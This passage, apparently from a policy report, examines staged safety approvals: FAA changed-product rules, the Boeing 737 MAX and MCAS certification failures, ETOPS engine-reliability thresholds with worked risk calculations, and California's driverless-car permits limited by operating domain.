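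The committee suggested posting each proposed exception on an FAA website, after removing confidential business information. The FAA could skip this step if it had already taken comments on a similar proposal, or if it thought the level of safety was high enough that comments would be unlikely to help. The second condition is weak because outsiders might disagree with the FAA about whether the level of safety is that high.

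The process would not cover the other exceptions, so a company could avoid public comment by persuading the FAA that today's rule would not materially improve safety, instead of arguing that complying would be impractical. The authorities have proposed merging these two exceptions, but industry wants to keep them separate.

A company can also support either exception by offering a safeguard that goes beyond the old rule but does not fully meet the new one. The FAA has accepted such safeguards, and the committee wants the regulations to define them. The agency would record the safeguard in the certification basis, and the exception would lapse if a later change weakened the safeguard.

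### The votes and the FAA's response

Nobody on the committee formally dissented from either report. In 2024, 12 members agreed with the report as written, 11 agreed with comments and two did not vote. In 2026, 16 agreed as written, six agreed with comments or exceptions and one did not vote.

Some of the 2024 comments were critical. Textron Aviation said last-minute revisions had left members too little time for a full review. The Aircraft Electronics Association thought the report focused too much on large aircraft and their manufacturers, and wanted more help for companies that modify aircraft without access to the original design data. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association did not want the new thresholds for substantial changes to apply to small aircraft already in service.

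The near-unanimous vote is less reassuring because all the voting members in 2026 came from aerospace companies or their trade associations. Regulators took part as observers. Pilots' unions and passenger groups, which might have taken a different view of how often old rules should apply, had no vote.

The committee can only advise the FAA. In July 2025 the agency asked it to define key terms more clearly and to develop its proposals on affected areas, exceptions and record-keeping. The FAA extended the committee's charter in March 2026 so that it could finish this work. The committee submitted the addendum on 8 July, a week before the charter expired. As of 17 August 2026, section 21.101 did not include any of the proposed changes.

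## The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. It approved later versions through a series of amended type certificates, and in March 2017 it approved the first 737 MAX, the fourth generation. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. On both flights, false readings from a sensor caused a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly.

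Boeing extended a 1960s design once more, and during development it also widened the operating range of MCAS from rare high-speed manoeuvres to include low-speed flight.

### An old design with new engines

In early 2011 Boeing was considering a completely new aircraft to replace the 737. Airbus had begun offering more efficient engines on its rival A320, and American Airlines was about to order hundreds of A320s. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), this pressure led Boeing to put new engines on the 737 instead, which would save time and money.

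The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines farther forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions, this placement made the nose more likely to pitch up, which can lead to a stall, where the wings lose lift. Boeing's submission to the FAA listed 201 significant changes from the previous generation, the 737 NG.

In July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX was a significant change under section 21.101, so the rules of that year applied by default. After the crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities, to examine how the FAA had certified the flight controls. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that the MAX was certified under a mixture of rules dating from 1967 to 2012. The then-current rule on system safety applied, but about 40 other rules had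 listed exceptions.

#### Crew alerting

The most disputed exception concerned the crew-alerting system, which tells pilots what has gone wrong. Since 1982 most new airliners have had a central display that lists faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The MAX had to meet parts of the current crew-alerting rule, but the FAA excused Boeing from others, including the requirements that warnings and cautions reach pilots through at least two senses and that the system prevent inappropriate alerts.

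In an internal presentation in June 2012, Boeing staff acknowledged that the 737's existing alerts would not meet the latest rule. They planned to argue that compliance was impractical because the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and the FAA eventually agreed. Boeing also argued that different cockpits might confuse pilots who flew both generations.

That second argument has some merit, since a pilot under stress may reach for a familiar control. But it depended on MAX pilots being experienced 737 NG pilots. As JATR pointed out, the MAX was the first 737 model that some airlines, such as Air Canada, had bought, and the Ethiopian first officer had gone straight to the MAX. The exception was therefore based on a narrower group of pilots than the group that flew the aircraft.

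#### The aim of avoiding simulator training

Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. The MAX's chief project engineer told House committee staff that this was a "design objective". In 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots could not fly the two generations interchangeably. The FAA later approved computer-based training that it estimated would take about two hours.

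Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, a backup source of speed information, partly because including it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft operating manual, so pilots did not know it existed, and the FAA board that set the training requirements did not fully understand it.

### How Boeing widened MCAS

The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* explains that Boeing added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the oncoming air. When this angle grew too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

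Boeing originally designed MCAS to activate only at high speed, and only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. Airline pilots rarely fly manoeuvres that produce these conditions. In March 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that situation.

| | Original MCAS | MCAS after the 2016 change |
|---|---|---|
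| Speed | High | High and low |
| G-force | Above a set level | Could activate in ordinary 1g flight |
| Largest tail movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Angle-of-attack sensors used at a time | One | One |

Dropping the g-force condition also removed a check on the angle-of-attack sensor. Under the original design, a false reading alone would not have activated MCAS in level flight, because the g-force would have been too low. After the change, a false reading from one sensor could activate it. The MAX had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

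Boeing engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because the company had already used it on a military tanker based on the 767. But the MAX version lacked three protections found in the tanker's version, which used at least two sensors, moved the tail only once per activation and let pilots override it by pulling back on the control column.

In December 2015 an engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft, engineers discussed what would happen if the sensor failed and concluded that they did not need to redesign MCAS.

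#### The analyses that Boeing did not repeat

Boeing analysed possible failures using Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which contained only the high-speed settings. It added the low-speed settings in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high-speed flight was the critical case, so it did not update the safety assessment when it added the low-speed settings.

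Boeing's analysis of angle-of-attack failures examined a worst case in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave false readings. Boeing already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis after introducing MCAS. It therefore missed the simpler failure that occurred in both accidents, in which one sensor gave false readings and MCAS acted on them.

The safety assessment also took credit for the aircraft rarely being in certain flight conditions. A hazardous MCAS failure had to have a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million, and Boeing calculated it as

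probability of hazard = probability of system failure × probability of being in those conditions.

Boeing set the second probability at 1 in 1,000, so a system failure probability of 1 in 10,000 was enough to meet the target. Without the 1-in-1,000 factor, the system's failure probability would have had to be 1,000 times lower. JATR objected that the figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this purpose. The figure is especially hard to defend for a function that can activate in ordinary flight.

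### The four-second assumption

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with an MCAS failure. It expected them to take one second to recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault in which the tail keeps moving by itself, and three more to react. MCAS moved the tail at 0.27 degrees per second, so in those four seconds it would move a little over 1 degree, which Boeing thought pilots could easily correct. If a crew took a little over nine seconds, the tail would move the full 2.5 degrees.

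The assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) found no studies to support it. Three of those seconds date back to at least 1968, when pilots watched their autopilots more closely. Airline pilots on routine flights also don't expect a failure, unlike test pilots, who know which one is coming.

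Boeing had its own evidence against the assumption. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and described the result as "catastrophic". The House committee found that Boeing did not give the FAA the test result.

Boeing also assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would return the aircraft to balanced flight after each one. If they did not, each activation could move the tail farther.

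#### What happened on the flights

The Lion Air investigation, which the House committee quotes, traced the sequence of events to an angle-of-attack sensor that read 21 degrees too high. A Florida company had refurbished the sensor, and the installation test had not detected the error. The false reading made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and it corrupted the airspeed and altitude displays. MCAS began pushing the nose down once the crew retracted the flaps.

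The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed. The alert did not work on most of the fleet because Boeing had linked it to an optional display that airlines such as Lion Air had not bought. Boeing employees knew this but did not tell the airlines.

The pilots therefore faced several alarms at once, which did not look like an ordinary runaway stabiliser. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this problem in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had considered an MCAS failure in its hazard assessment, but neither the assessment nor Boeing's simulator tests included all the alerts that a faulty sensor would set off. The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently from what Boeing had assumed on both accident flights and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same problem but landed safely.

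Delay also made recovery harder. If the crew switched off the electric trim before correcting the tail's angle, they had to correct it by turning a wheel by hand, which took more force the faster the plane was flying and the further the angle was from where it should have been.

### Boeing's and the FAA's accounts

Boeing told the House committee that its experts had considered repeated activation caused by a faulty sensor and concluded that pilots could manage it with well-understood techniques. Koenig and Krisher also reported in *Safety board* Boeing's view that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. In February 2019, before the second crash, the FAA's head of aviation safety called the Lion Air accident a "one-off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance.

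Poor maintenance contributed to the Lion Air crash, and the crew on the previous flight had landed safely. But less than five months later, a second crew lost control of a MAX, after the FAA had ordered airlines to add the runaway-stabiliser procedure to their manuals. Boeing's assessment had to hold for the range of pilots who would fly the aircraft, and it depended on nearly all of them responding quickly to a confusing failure. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reported that the NTSB had recommended that the FAA require better ways of testing such assumptions.

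Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Republicans called it "partisan". The report's language is harsher than JATR's, but on MCAS it relies heavily on Boeing's documents, and its main technical findings agree with those of JATR and the NTSB.

### Delegation and disclosure

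The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. At the time of the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45, including 24 engineers. Many countries delegate this way because manufacturers have the most technical expertise. The JATR team did not consider extensive delegation unsafe as long as the regulator stayed closely involved.

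The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving two important safety documents related to MCAS. It delegated one approval to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, two months before it certified the aircraft. JATR thought FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA.

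Boeing says that it told regulators "on numerous occasions" that MCAS had expanded to low speeds, and that FAA staff saw it working on test flights. However, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that in early briefings Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification to an existing system and said it would activate only in limited conditions. Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe the expansion. Both accounts could be true if some FAA staff knew about the change but those responsible for the safety analysis had no clear description of it.

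### Would a new type certificate have prevented the accidents?

A committee set up by the US Secretary of Transportation asked a wide range of experts whether a new type certificate would have brought closer scrutiny or produced a safer aircraft, and they consistently said it would not. A Boeing engineer who worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because an amended certificate had let Boeing avoid many modern safety rules. The House committee thought a new certificate might have helped expose the risks.

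JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules when they chose an amended certificate, but it saw a flaw in the rules' focus on changes and the areas they affect. The angle-of-attack sensors, which Boeing had carried over unchanged from the 737 NG, fell outside the review because MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS. JATR recommended that reviews also cover areas "affecting a change".

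Some of the other problems had little to do with the type of certificate.

| Problem | Would a new type certificate have fixed it? |
|---|---|
| Older crew-alerting rules | Yes, unless the FAA had granted an exemption |
| Unchanged sensors outside the review | Probably |
| MCAS described in fragments across revised 737 NG documents | Partly |
| No new safety analysis after Boeing widened MCAS | Not by itself |
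| The four-second assumption | No, because the guidance also covered new designs |
| Delegation of MCAS safety documents to Boeing | No |

Boeing's 787 supports the experts' view. It was a new design with a new type certificate, yet the FAA grounded it in 2013 after two battery failures. The NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had not caught the gap.

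A new certificate for the same aircraft would therefore probably have given the pilots clearer alerts, but might have left the flaws in MCAS. Requiring one could have had a larger effect by changing Boeing's decision in 2011. If updating the 737 had saved less time and money, Boeing might have built the new aircraft it was considering, which might not have needed MCAS. Nobody can know whether that aircraft would have been safer.

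### The return to service and the 2020 Act

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020. The FAA's review identified three main faults in MCAS: its reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the tail. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. It allows one activation each time the angle of attack becomes too high and limits the tail's movement so that pilots can still control the aircraft with the column. The FAA also required a working sensor-disagreement alert, changes to some wiring, revised procedures and simulator training for pilots. Boeing had recommended simulator training in January 2020.

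In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several of the failures in disclosure and delegation. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate safety-critical controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates safety findings on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond.

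The Act also gave manufacturers two years to finish certifying airliners without modern crew-alerting systems. Two versions of the MAX, the smaller 737-7 and the larger 737-10, were still uncertified at the deadline in December 2022. Boeing argued that giving them a different alerting system from the rest of the MAX fleet could confuse pilots who flew several versions. Congress then exempted aircraft whose makers had applied for certification before the Act became law, but required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

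The FAA has since certified both versions. Gulf News' *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* reported the approval of the 737-7 in August 2026, and the FAA issued an amended type certificate for the 737-10 on 20 October. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, describes the 737-10 as the first commercial aircraft certified under the Act's full requirements, which include more demanding safety assessments and evaluations of how pilots interact with the aircraft. Vasile (2026), in *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, says airlines should start receiving it in 2027.

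The 737-10 has an enhanced system for detecting false angle-of-attack readings. Its certification also triggered deadlines for the rest of the fleet. From October 2027, newly certificated 737s must have protection against false readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have until October 2029, almost 11 years after the Lion Air crash, to add both to the MAX aircraft they already fly.

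## Permission to fly twin-engine aircraft farther from an airport

An airline can expand an aircraft's use without changing its design by flying it farther from airports. A twin-engine aircraft that loses an engine over Europe can usually land within minutes, but over the middle of the Pacific it may have to fly for three hours on the remaining engine. US rules therefore limit how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport where it could land, and the FAA has extended that limit in steps since 1985. The rules and approvals for these flights are called ETOPS, which originally referred to twin-engine aircraft and now stands for "extended operations".

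### The 60-minute limit

The limit dates from the age of piston engines. From 1936, airlines with twin-engine aircraft had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along a route. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), a 1953 rule required airliners with two or three engines to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport. The 60-minute limit is the distance the aircraft could fly in that time in still air with one engine stopped. The government exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964.

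Piston engines failed often enough to justify this. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013) reports that in 1952 they failed about once every 4,000 flight hours. An aircraft lost two engines about once every 8 million hours. A fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would therefore average one double failure every 16 years.

Jet engines were much more reliable, and manufacturers and airlines pressed for a longer limit. In 1977 the FAA allowed some flights in the Caribbean to go up to 75 minutes from an airport. In February 1985 TWA flew a specially modified Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris, with 11 FAA representatives on board, on a route up to 75 minutes from the nearest suitable airport. The more direct route saved only 76 nautical miles.

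That June, the FAA published guidance that let approved airlines fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in December 1988 it raised the maximum to 180. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific, but only for flights on which weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute route. The FAA (2007) then turned its guidance into regulations and allowed routes beyond 180 minutes.

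### Two approvals

A twin-engine aircraft needs two approvals before it can fly these routes. The manufacturer obtains one for the design of a particular combination of aircraft and engine, and the airline obtains the other for its own maintenance, flight planning and training. The flight manual of an approved design must include a statement that the design approval "does not constitute operational approval to conduct ETOPS".

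Under the original system, an airline had to fly a particular aircraft and engine for 12 months before it could apply for 120-minute approval, then operate under that approval for another 12 months before it could apply for 180-minute approval. Aircraft designs went through the same stages. GE Aerospace's *CFM56-7-Powered Boeing 737 Receives 180-Minute ETOPS Approval* (1999) reports that the 737 models of the time gained 120-minute approval in late 1998 and 180-minute approval in September 1999.

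The FAA later let airlines shorten or skip the waiting periods if they had equivalent evidence, such as experience with a related engine or a programme of simulated ETOPS flights. By 2008 it had granted most of the later airline approvals this way. An airline still has to complete at least one validation flight before approval.

### Preventing diversions and protecting them

The FAA describes the aim of ETOPS as "preclude and protect". Airlines and manufacturers should prevent failures that force an aircraft to divert, and they should make sure it can land safely if it has to divert anyway.

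Much of the prevention is maintenance. A trained mechanic checks the aircraft shortly before departure, and the airline tracks how much oil each engine uses. It also avoids having one person work on both engines at the same time, since that person could make the same mistake on both.

The aircraft needs at least three independent sources of electrical power and enough fire suppression in the cargo hold to last the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. The airline must choose diversion airports with acceptable weather and load enough fuel to reach one even if the cabin loses pressure, which forces the aircraft to descend to an altitude where it burns more fuel.

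These protections worked on a United Airlines flight from Auckland to Los Angeles in March 2003. The crew of the Boeing 777 shut down an engine over the Pacific after a bearing failed and the oil overheated. They then flew for 177 minutes against headwinds to Kona, Hawaii, where they landed safely. Strong enough headwinds can make such a diversion last longer than the approved time, because approvals up to 180 minutes assume still air.

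Engine problems cause only about a quarter of diversions, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. The rest have causes such as illness on board or the failure of other systems, which can also affect aircraft with three or four engines. Boeing studied a four-engine aircraft carrying normal fuel reserves on a 16-hour route. If the cabin lost pressure between roughly 7 and 12.5 hours into the flight, the aircraft could not reach its origin or its destination at low altitude. Since 2007, passenger aircraft with three or four engines have also had to meet some ETOPS requirements when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport.

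#### Limits on routes beyond 180 minutes

For twin-engine aircraft, the FAA ties most approvals beyond 180 minutes to specific regions, and it expects airlines to stay within 180 minutes where they can. One reason is that a longer diversion carries more risk. Another is that the FAA did not want longer limits to give governments a further excuse to neglect remote airports, which were already closing or cutting services. The US military had abandoned diversion fields at Adak and Wake Island. Permission to rely on one safeguard, the engines, could therefore weaken another, the availability of diversion airports.

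### The reliability thresholds

The main measure of engine reliability is the in-flight shutdown rate, the number of shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. A twin-engine aircraft that flies for 10 hours accumulates 20 engine-hours. The FAA averages the rate over the previous 12 months across all aircraft of that type worldwide, including those on short routes.

As of September 2026, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, Appendix K to Part 25 of the US aviation regulations, normally requires a design to have 250,000 engine-hours of experience across the world fleet. The engine shutdown rate must also be low enough for the diversion time the manufacturer wants.

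| Maximum diversion time | Year the FAA introduced it | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 2007 | 0.01 |

At the first step, a manufacturer whose engines have a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can get 120-minute approval only with a list of corrective actions that would bring the rate down to 0.02. Section 21.4 of the regulations sets the same three figures for aircraft already in ETOPS service. Once all the airlines have made the required corrections, the 120-minute fleet also has to stay at or below 0.02.

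### Illustration: the chance of losing both engines

Suppose each engine fails *r* times per hour on average, a flight lasts *T* hours and the nearest airport is always *d* hours away. The chance that one of the two engines fails during the flight is about 2*rT*. The chance that the other then fails during the diversion is about *rd*. If the failures are independent,

chance of losing both engines ≈ 2*r*²*Td*.

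For a ten-hour flight, this gives:

| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Diversion time | Chance of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 hours | 1 × 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |
| 0.02 | 3 hours | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ (1 in 42 million) |
| 0.01 | 5 hours | 1 × 10⁻⁸ (1 in 100 million) |

The risk falls at each step even though the diversion gets longer, because the risk depends on the square of the shutdown rate. These figures are probably too high for independent failures, because aircraft spend only part of a flight at the greatest distance from an airport and engines are far more likely to fail during take-off and climb than in cruise.

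The FAA used similar reasoning to justify routes more than 180 minutes from an airport. The risk index in its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) multiplies the length of the route by the average diversion distance and the square of the engine failure rate. If the rate falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the average diversion distance can rise from 800 to 3,200 nautical miles on the same route without changing the index. The FAA and its advisers concluded that at 0.01, independent engine failures no longer needed to limit the diversion time. Other systems, such as fire suppression, would limit it instead.

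The rules openly allow wider use in exchange for better engines, and the manufacturer has to show the improvement first. But the index holds the risk per flight constant and doesn't account for the number of flights. Twin-engine ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, at least a thirtyfold increase, and no threshold in the rules depends on that total. At a rate of 0.01, with 1,000 ten-hour flights a day and three-hour diversions, an aircraft would lose both engines through independent failures about once in 450 years.

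#### Why common causes matter more

Twin-engine jets lost power in both engines twice in 2001. In March, a United Airlines 767 briefly lost both while climbing out of Hawaii, and the crew restarted them. In August, an Air Transat A330 leaked most of its fuel over the Atlantic, and the pilots glided to a landing in the Azores.

The calculation does not cover events like these, in which a single cause affected both engines. Suppose one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. At a shutdown rate of 0.02, the chance of losing both engines this way on a ten-hour flight is 4 × 10⁻⁷, about 17 times the chance of two independent failures. Halving the shutdown rate would halve this risk but cut the risk of two independent failures to a quarter. Staying closer to an airport may not help much either if both engines stop together. Defense Daily made a similar comparison, but its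 estimate that common causes raise the risk 1,668 times looks about 100 times too high given its assumption.

The FAA agreed in 2003 that the biggest threats on long flights were multiple failures with a common cause, failures that lead to other failures, and running out of fuel. Extra engines give limited protection against these threats. An Eastern Airlines L-1011 nearly lost all three engines because mechanics had fitted parts to them incorrectly, and volcanic ash over Alaska badly damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747. Besides setting maintenance rules, the 2007 regulations therefore require new ETOPS designs to warn the crew of low fuel while they can still reach a diversion airport.

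### Illustration: how much experience supports a claimed rate

A fleet with five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours has a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, which meets the threshold for 180 minutes, but its true rate could be higher. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 0.042, more than twice the threshold, because engines with that true rate would have five or fewer shutdowns in 250,000 hours about 5% of the time. At that rate, two independent failures would be more than four times as likely as at 0.02.

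A perfect record also leaves some doubt. If a fleet has no shutdowns in *T* hours, the 95% upper limit is about

3/*T* shutdowns per hour.

For 250,000 engine-hours, this limit is 0.012 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, so even a fleet with no shutdowns would not quite demonstrate the rate of 0.01 required for the longest routes. That would take about 300,000 engine-hours. GE Aviation announced that its GE90 engine had logged more than 100,000 flight hours on Boeing 777s with no in-flight shutdowns. If those are engine-hours, the record was consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.03.

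Small airlines have the opposite problem. In the FAA's example, ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year. One shutdown gives the airline a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, and because the FAA uses a 12-month average, the rate stays above the 0.01 limit for a year. An airline with 100 such aircraft could have seven shutdowns in a year and remain below the limit.

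#### The analysis of causes

Because the rate alone is not enough evidence, Appendix K also requires the manufacturer to investigate what went wrong. The manufacturer must list every in-flight shutdown, every unplanned ground shutdown and every occasion when an engine kept running but did not give the thrust the crew wanted. For each event, it must report the engine's history, the weather, the circumstances and the cause. It must then identify corrective actions, which the approved aircraft must incorporate.

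The shutdown rate leaves out some engine problems. Defense Daily pointed out that a crew may reduce a troubled engine to idle and finish the flight, which does not count as a shutdown. An airline could therefore have a low shutdown rate while its engines were developing faults.

When the FAA first approved twin-engine designs for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport in 1985, it had no numerical standard and required a fix for each problem it identified. It added rate thresholds in 1988, partly to avoid repeatedly changing the requirements for aircraft already in service.

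Appendix K does not require the manufacturer to provide a corrective action for each engine event if the fleet's rate is at or below 0.02, or 0.01 for routes beyond 180 minutes. This is a weakness because a fleet could meet the threshold by luck, and the manufacturer could then skip some of the work that would have revealed the fleet's problems. A separate assessment of the aircraft's systems reduces this risk because it still requires fixes for faults that significantly affect safety or reliability.

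### Early ETOPS and the Boeing 777

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly the 777 on 180-minute routes from its first day in service, before it had a service record. In 1994 the FAA agreed on special conditions that would allow this, an approach known as early ETOPS.

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003) lists five elements that together replaced the usual experience:

1. Boeing designed the aircraft and its engines for reliability.
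2. It applied lessons from problems with earlier aircraft.
3. It put each engine type through 3,000 simulated flight cycles, and an aircraft with each engine type through 1,000 cycles.
4. It had to demonstrate reliability during the test programme.
5. It set up a system to track and resolve problems.

The FAA thought none of these was sufficient by itself. Under the current rules, the tracking system must stay in place for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours after approval, and longer if the shutdown rate is too high or unstable. Under early ETOPS, the period of service experience therefore comes after approval instead of before it. A manufacturer can also combine at least 15,000 engine-hours of service with most of the early ETOPS tests.

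In 1995 the FAA gave 180-minute approval to both the Pratt & Whitney version of the 777 and its first operator, United, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Grants Full ETOPS To Boeing 777, United; JAA Plans 120-Minute Limit*. Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities would allow only 120 minutes at first. Norris reported in *Flight International* that the authorities also wanted 50,000 engine-hours of acceptable service before giving the General Electric version 180 minutes. Ron Woodard, who ran Boeing's airliner business, said the company had done "everything we need to for full 180 minutes ETOPS".

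Both approaches had good arguments behind them. Engineers can test a new engine under harsher conditions than airlines normally meet, and a year of uneventful flights may reveal little about a rare failure. A waiting period also costs airlines money and keeps a possibly safer aircraft off long routes. But engineers mostly test for failures that someone has thought of, while airline service exposes an aircraft to maintenance by ordinary mechanics, unusual weather and years of wear. Even with a 120-minute limit, European airlines could use the 777 on many routes while they gained experience with it.

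The later record gives some support to both. When the FAA reviewed the 777's early engine problems in 2003, it concluded that the tests could have revealed most of them. Inspectors had seen the first signs when they took the test engines apart, but recorded them as minor deviations and did not investigate how they might develop. Engineers understood their significance only after some of the same conditions caused shutdowns or diversions in airline service. The FAA responded by requiring a complete teardown and an analysis of anything abnormal.

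The FAA also found that the aircraft tests had concentrated on the wrong part of the flight. Boeing had flown many short cycles because engines fail most often during take-off and climb. Only 91 of the 1,000 cycles lasted two hours or more, so the tests could have missed problems that develop in cruise, such as trapped water freezing. The FAA shifted the requirement towards long flights and diversions on one engine.

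European authorities soon moved closer to the American position. In May 1998, the FAA certified the longer 777-300 and approved it for 180 minutes on the same day. Boeing (1998) expected the European authorities to do the same later that month.

DeSantis concluded in 2013 that no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger that ETOPS was meant to address. He excluded a British Airways 777 that crashed just short of the runway at Heathrow in 2008, because the landing was not part of the ETOPS portion of a flight. That is a fair reading of the rules, but the crash happened after ice in the fuel system restricted the flow to both engines, a common cause that neither the tests nor the aircraft's years of service had revealed in time. The good record is also not enough to determine which approach to the 777 was better, since accidents of this kind would have been rare under both.

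### How permission can shrink

The FAA keeps checking reliability after it grants approval. Manufacturers normally report monthly on engine shutdowns across the world fleet and on which airlines are flying ETOPS routes. If the shutdown rate rises above the threshold, manufacturers must tell airlines how to lower it. Airlines must investigate each shutdown and report it within 96 hours.

The FAA has said it will not revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high shutdown rate, which protects small airlines from being penalised for a single bad event. It first checks whether the airline is correcting the cause. If several shutdowns share a cause, or the airline's ETOPS programme has a systemic problem, the FAA can shorten the permitted diversion time or withdraw the approval until the airline fixes it. One serious event can also justify action, even if the rate is within the limit. If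 the fault is in the design, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that applies to every affected US-registered aircraft.

Airlines sometimes restrict their own operations first. In the 777's early years, British Airways suspended ETOPS flights with three of its aircraft after inspectors found metal in the chip detectors of two engines, according to FlightGlobal's *BA suspends 777IGW ETOPS operations*. Chip detectors catch metal particles in the oil, which can be an early sign of engine wear.

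In April 2018 the FAA cut the maximum diversion time for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from 330 minutes to 140. Several of these engines had failed, and inspections had found cracked blades in others. Rolls-Royce had determined that some compressor blades could vibrate at high thrust and gradually crack. When one engine stops in cruise, pilots normally increase the thrust of the other and may keep it high until they land. A long diversion would therefore expose the remaining engine to the conditions most likely to damage its blades.

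The two failures were no longer independent, since losing one engine made the other more likely to fail. If the remaining engine is ten times as likely to fail during a diversion, the chance of losing both is also ten times as high, even if the fleet's ordinary shutdown rate has barely changed. The FAA had described this danger in 2003, with the example of a worn engine failing under the extra load after the other had stopped.

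Airlines could keep flying the affected 787s, but had to reroute some long flights over water or use other aircraft. Because the approval specified a number of minutes, the FAA could reduce that number without grounding the fleet. By contrast, it had to ground the 737 MAX a year later.

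## Driverless car permits tied to roads, speeds and weather

California already approves self-driving cars, one kind of AI system, in stages. A company needs separate permits to test its cars with a person at the wheel, to test them with nobody at the wheel, and to offer them to the public. Each approval applies to particular roads and conditions, so the company usually has to apply again before its cars can drive on new roads or in new conditions.

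### The operational design domain

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its maker has designed it to drive itself. *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, describes a very wide domain that includes freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at any speed limit and any time of day. The cars can operate without a driver in all rain and fog, but not when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. Maps show the parts of the state where they are permitted.

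Most permits have covered a narrower range of driving conditions. In 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed Cruise, then part of General Motors, to run its commercial service only at night and at no more than 30 mph. The DMV's 2025 list of permit holders showed a different top speed for Amazon's Zoox in each of two cities.

| Company and year | Area | Speed | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
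| Cruise, 2021 | Parts of San Francisco, at night | Up to 30 mph | Light rain and fog |
| Waymo, 2021 | Parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties | Roads of up to 65 mph | Rain and light fog |
| Zoox, 2025 (testing) | Parts of Foster City and San Francisco | Up to 40 or 45 mph | Clear, light rain and fog |
| Waymo, November 2025 | Large parts of Northern and Southern California | Any speed limit | All but widespread snow or ice |

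A car has one task, so its operating domain is much easier to write down than the scope of a general-purpose AI model. But a wide domain can include difficult conditions without mentioning them. Waymo's description of its domain doesn't exclude construction zones or flooded roads, and its cars later had trouble with both.

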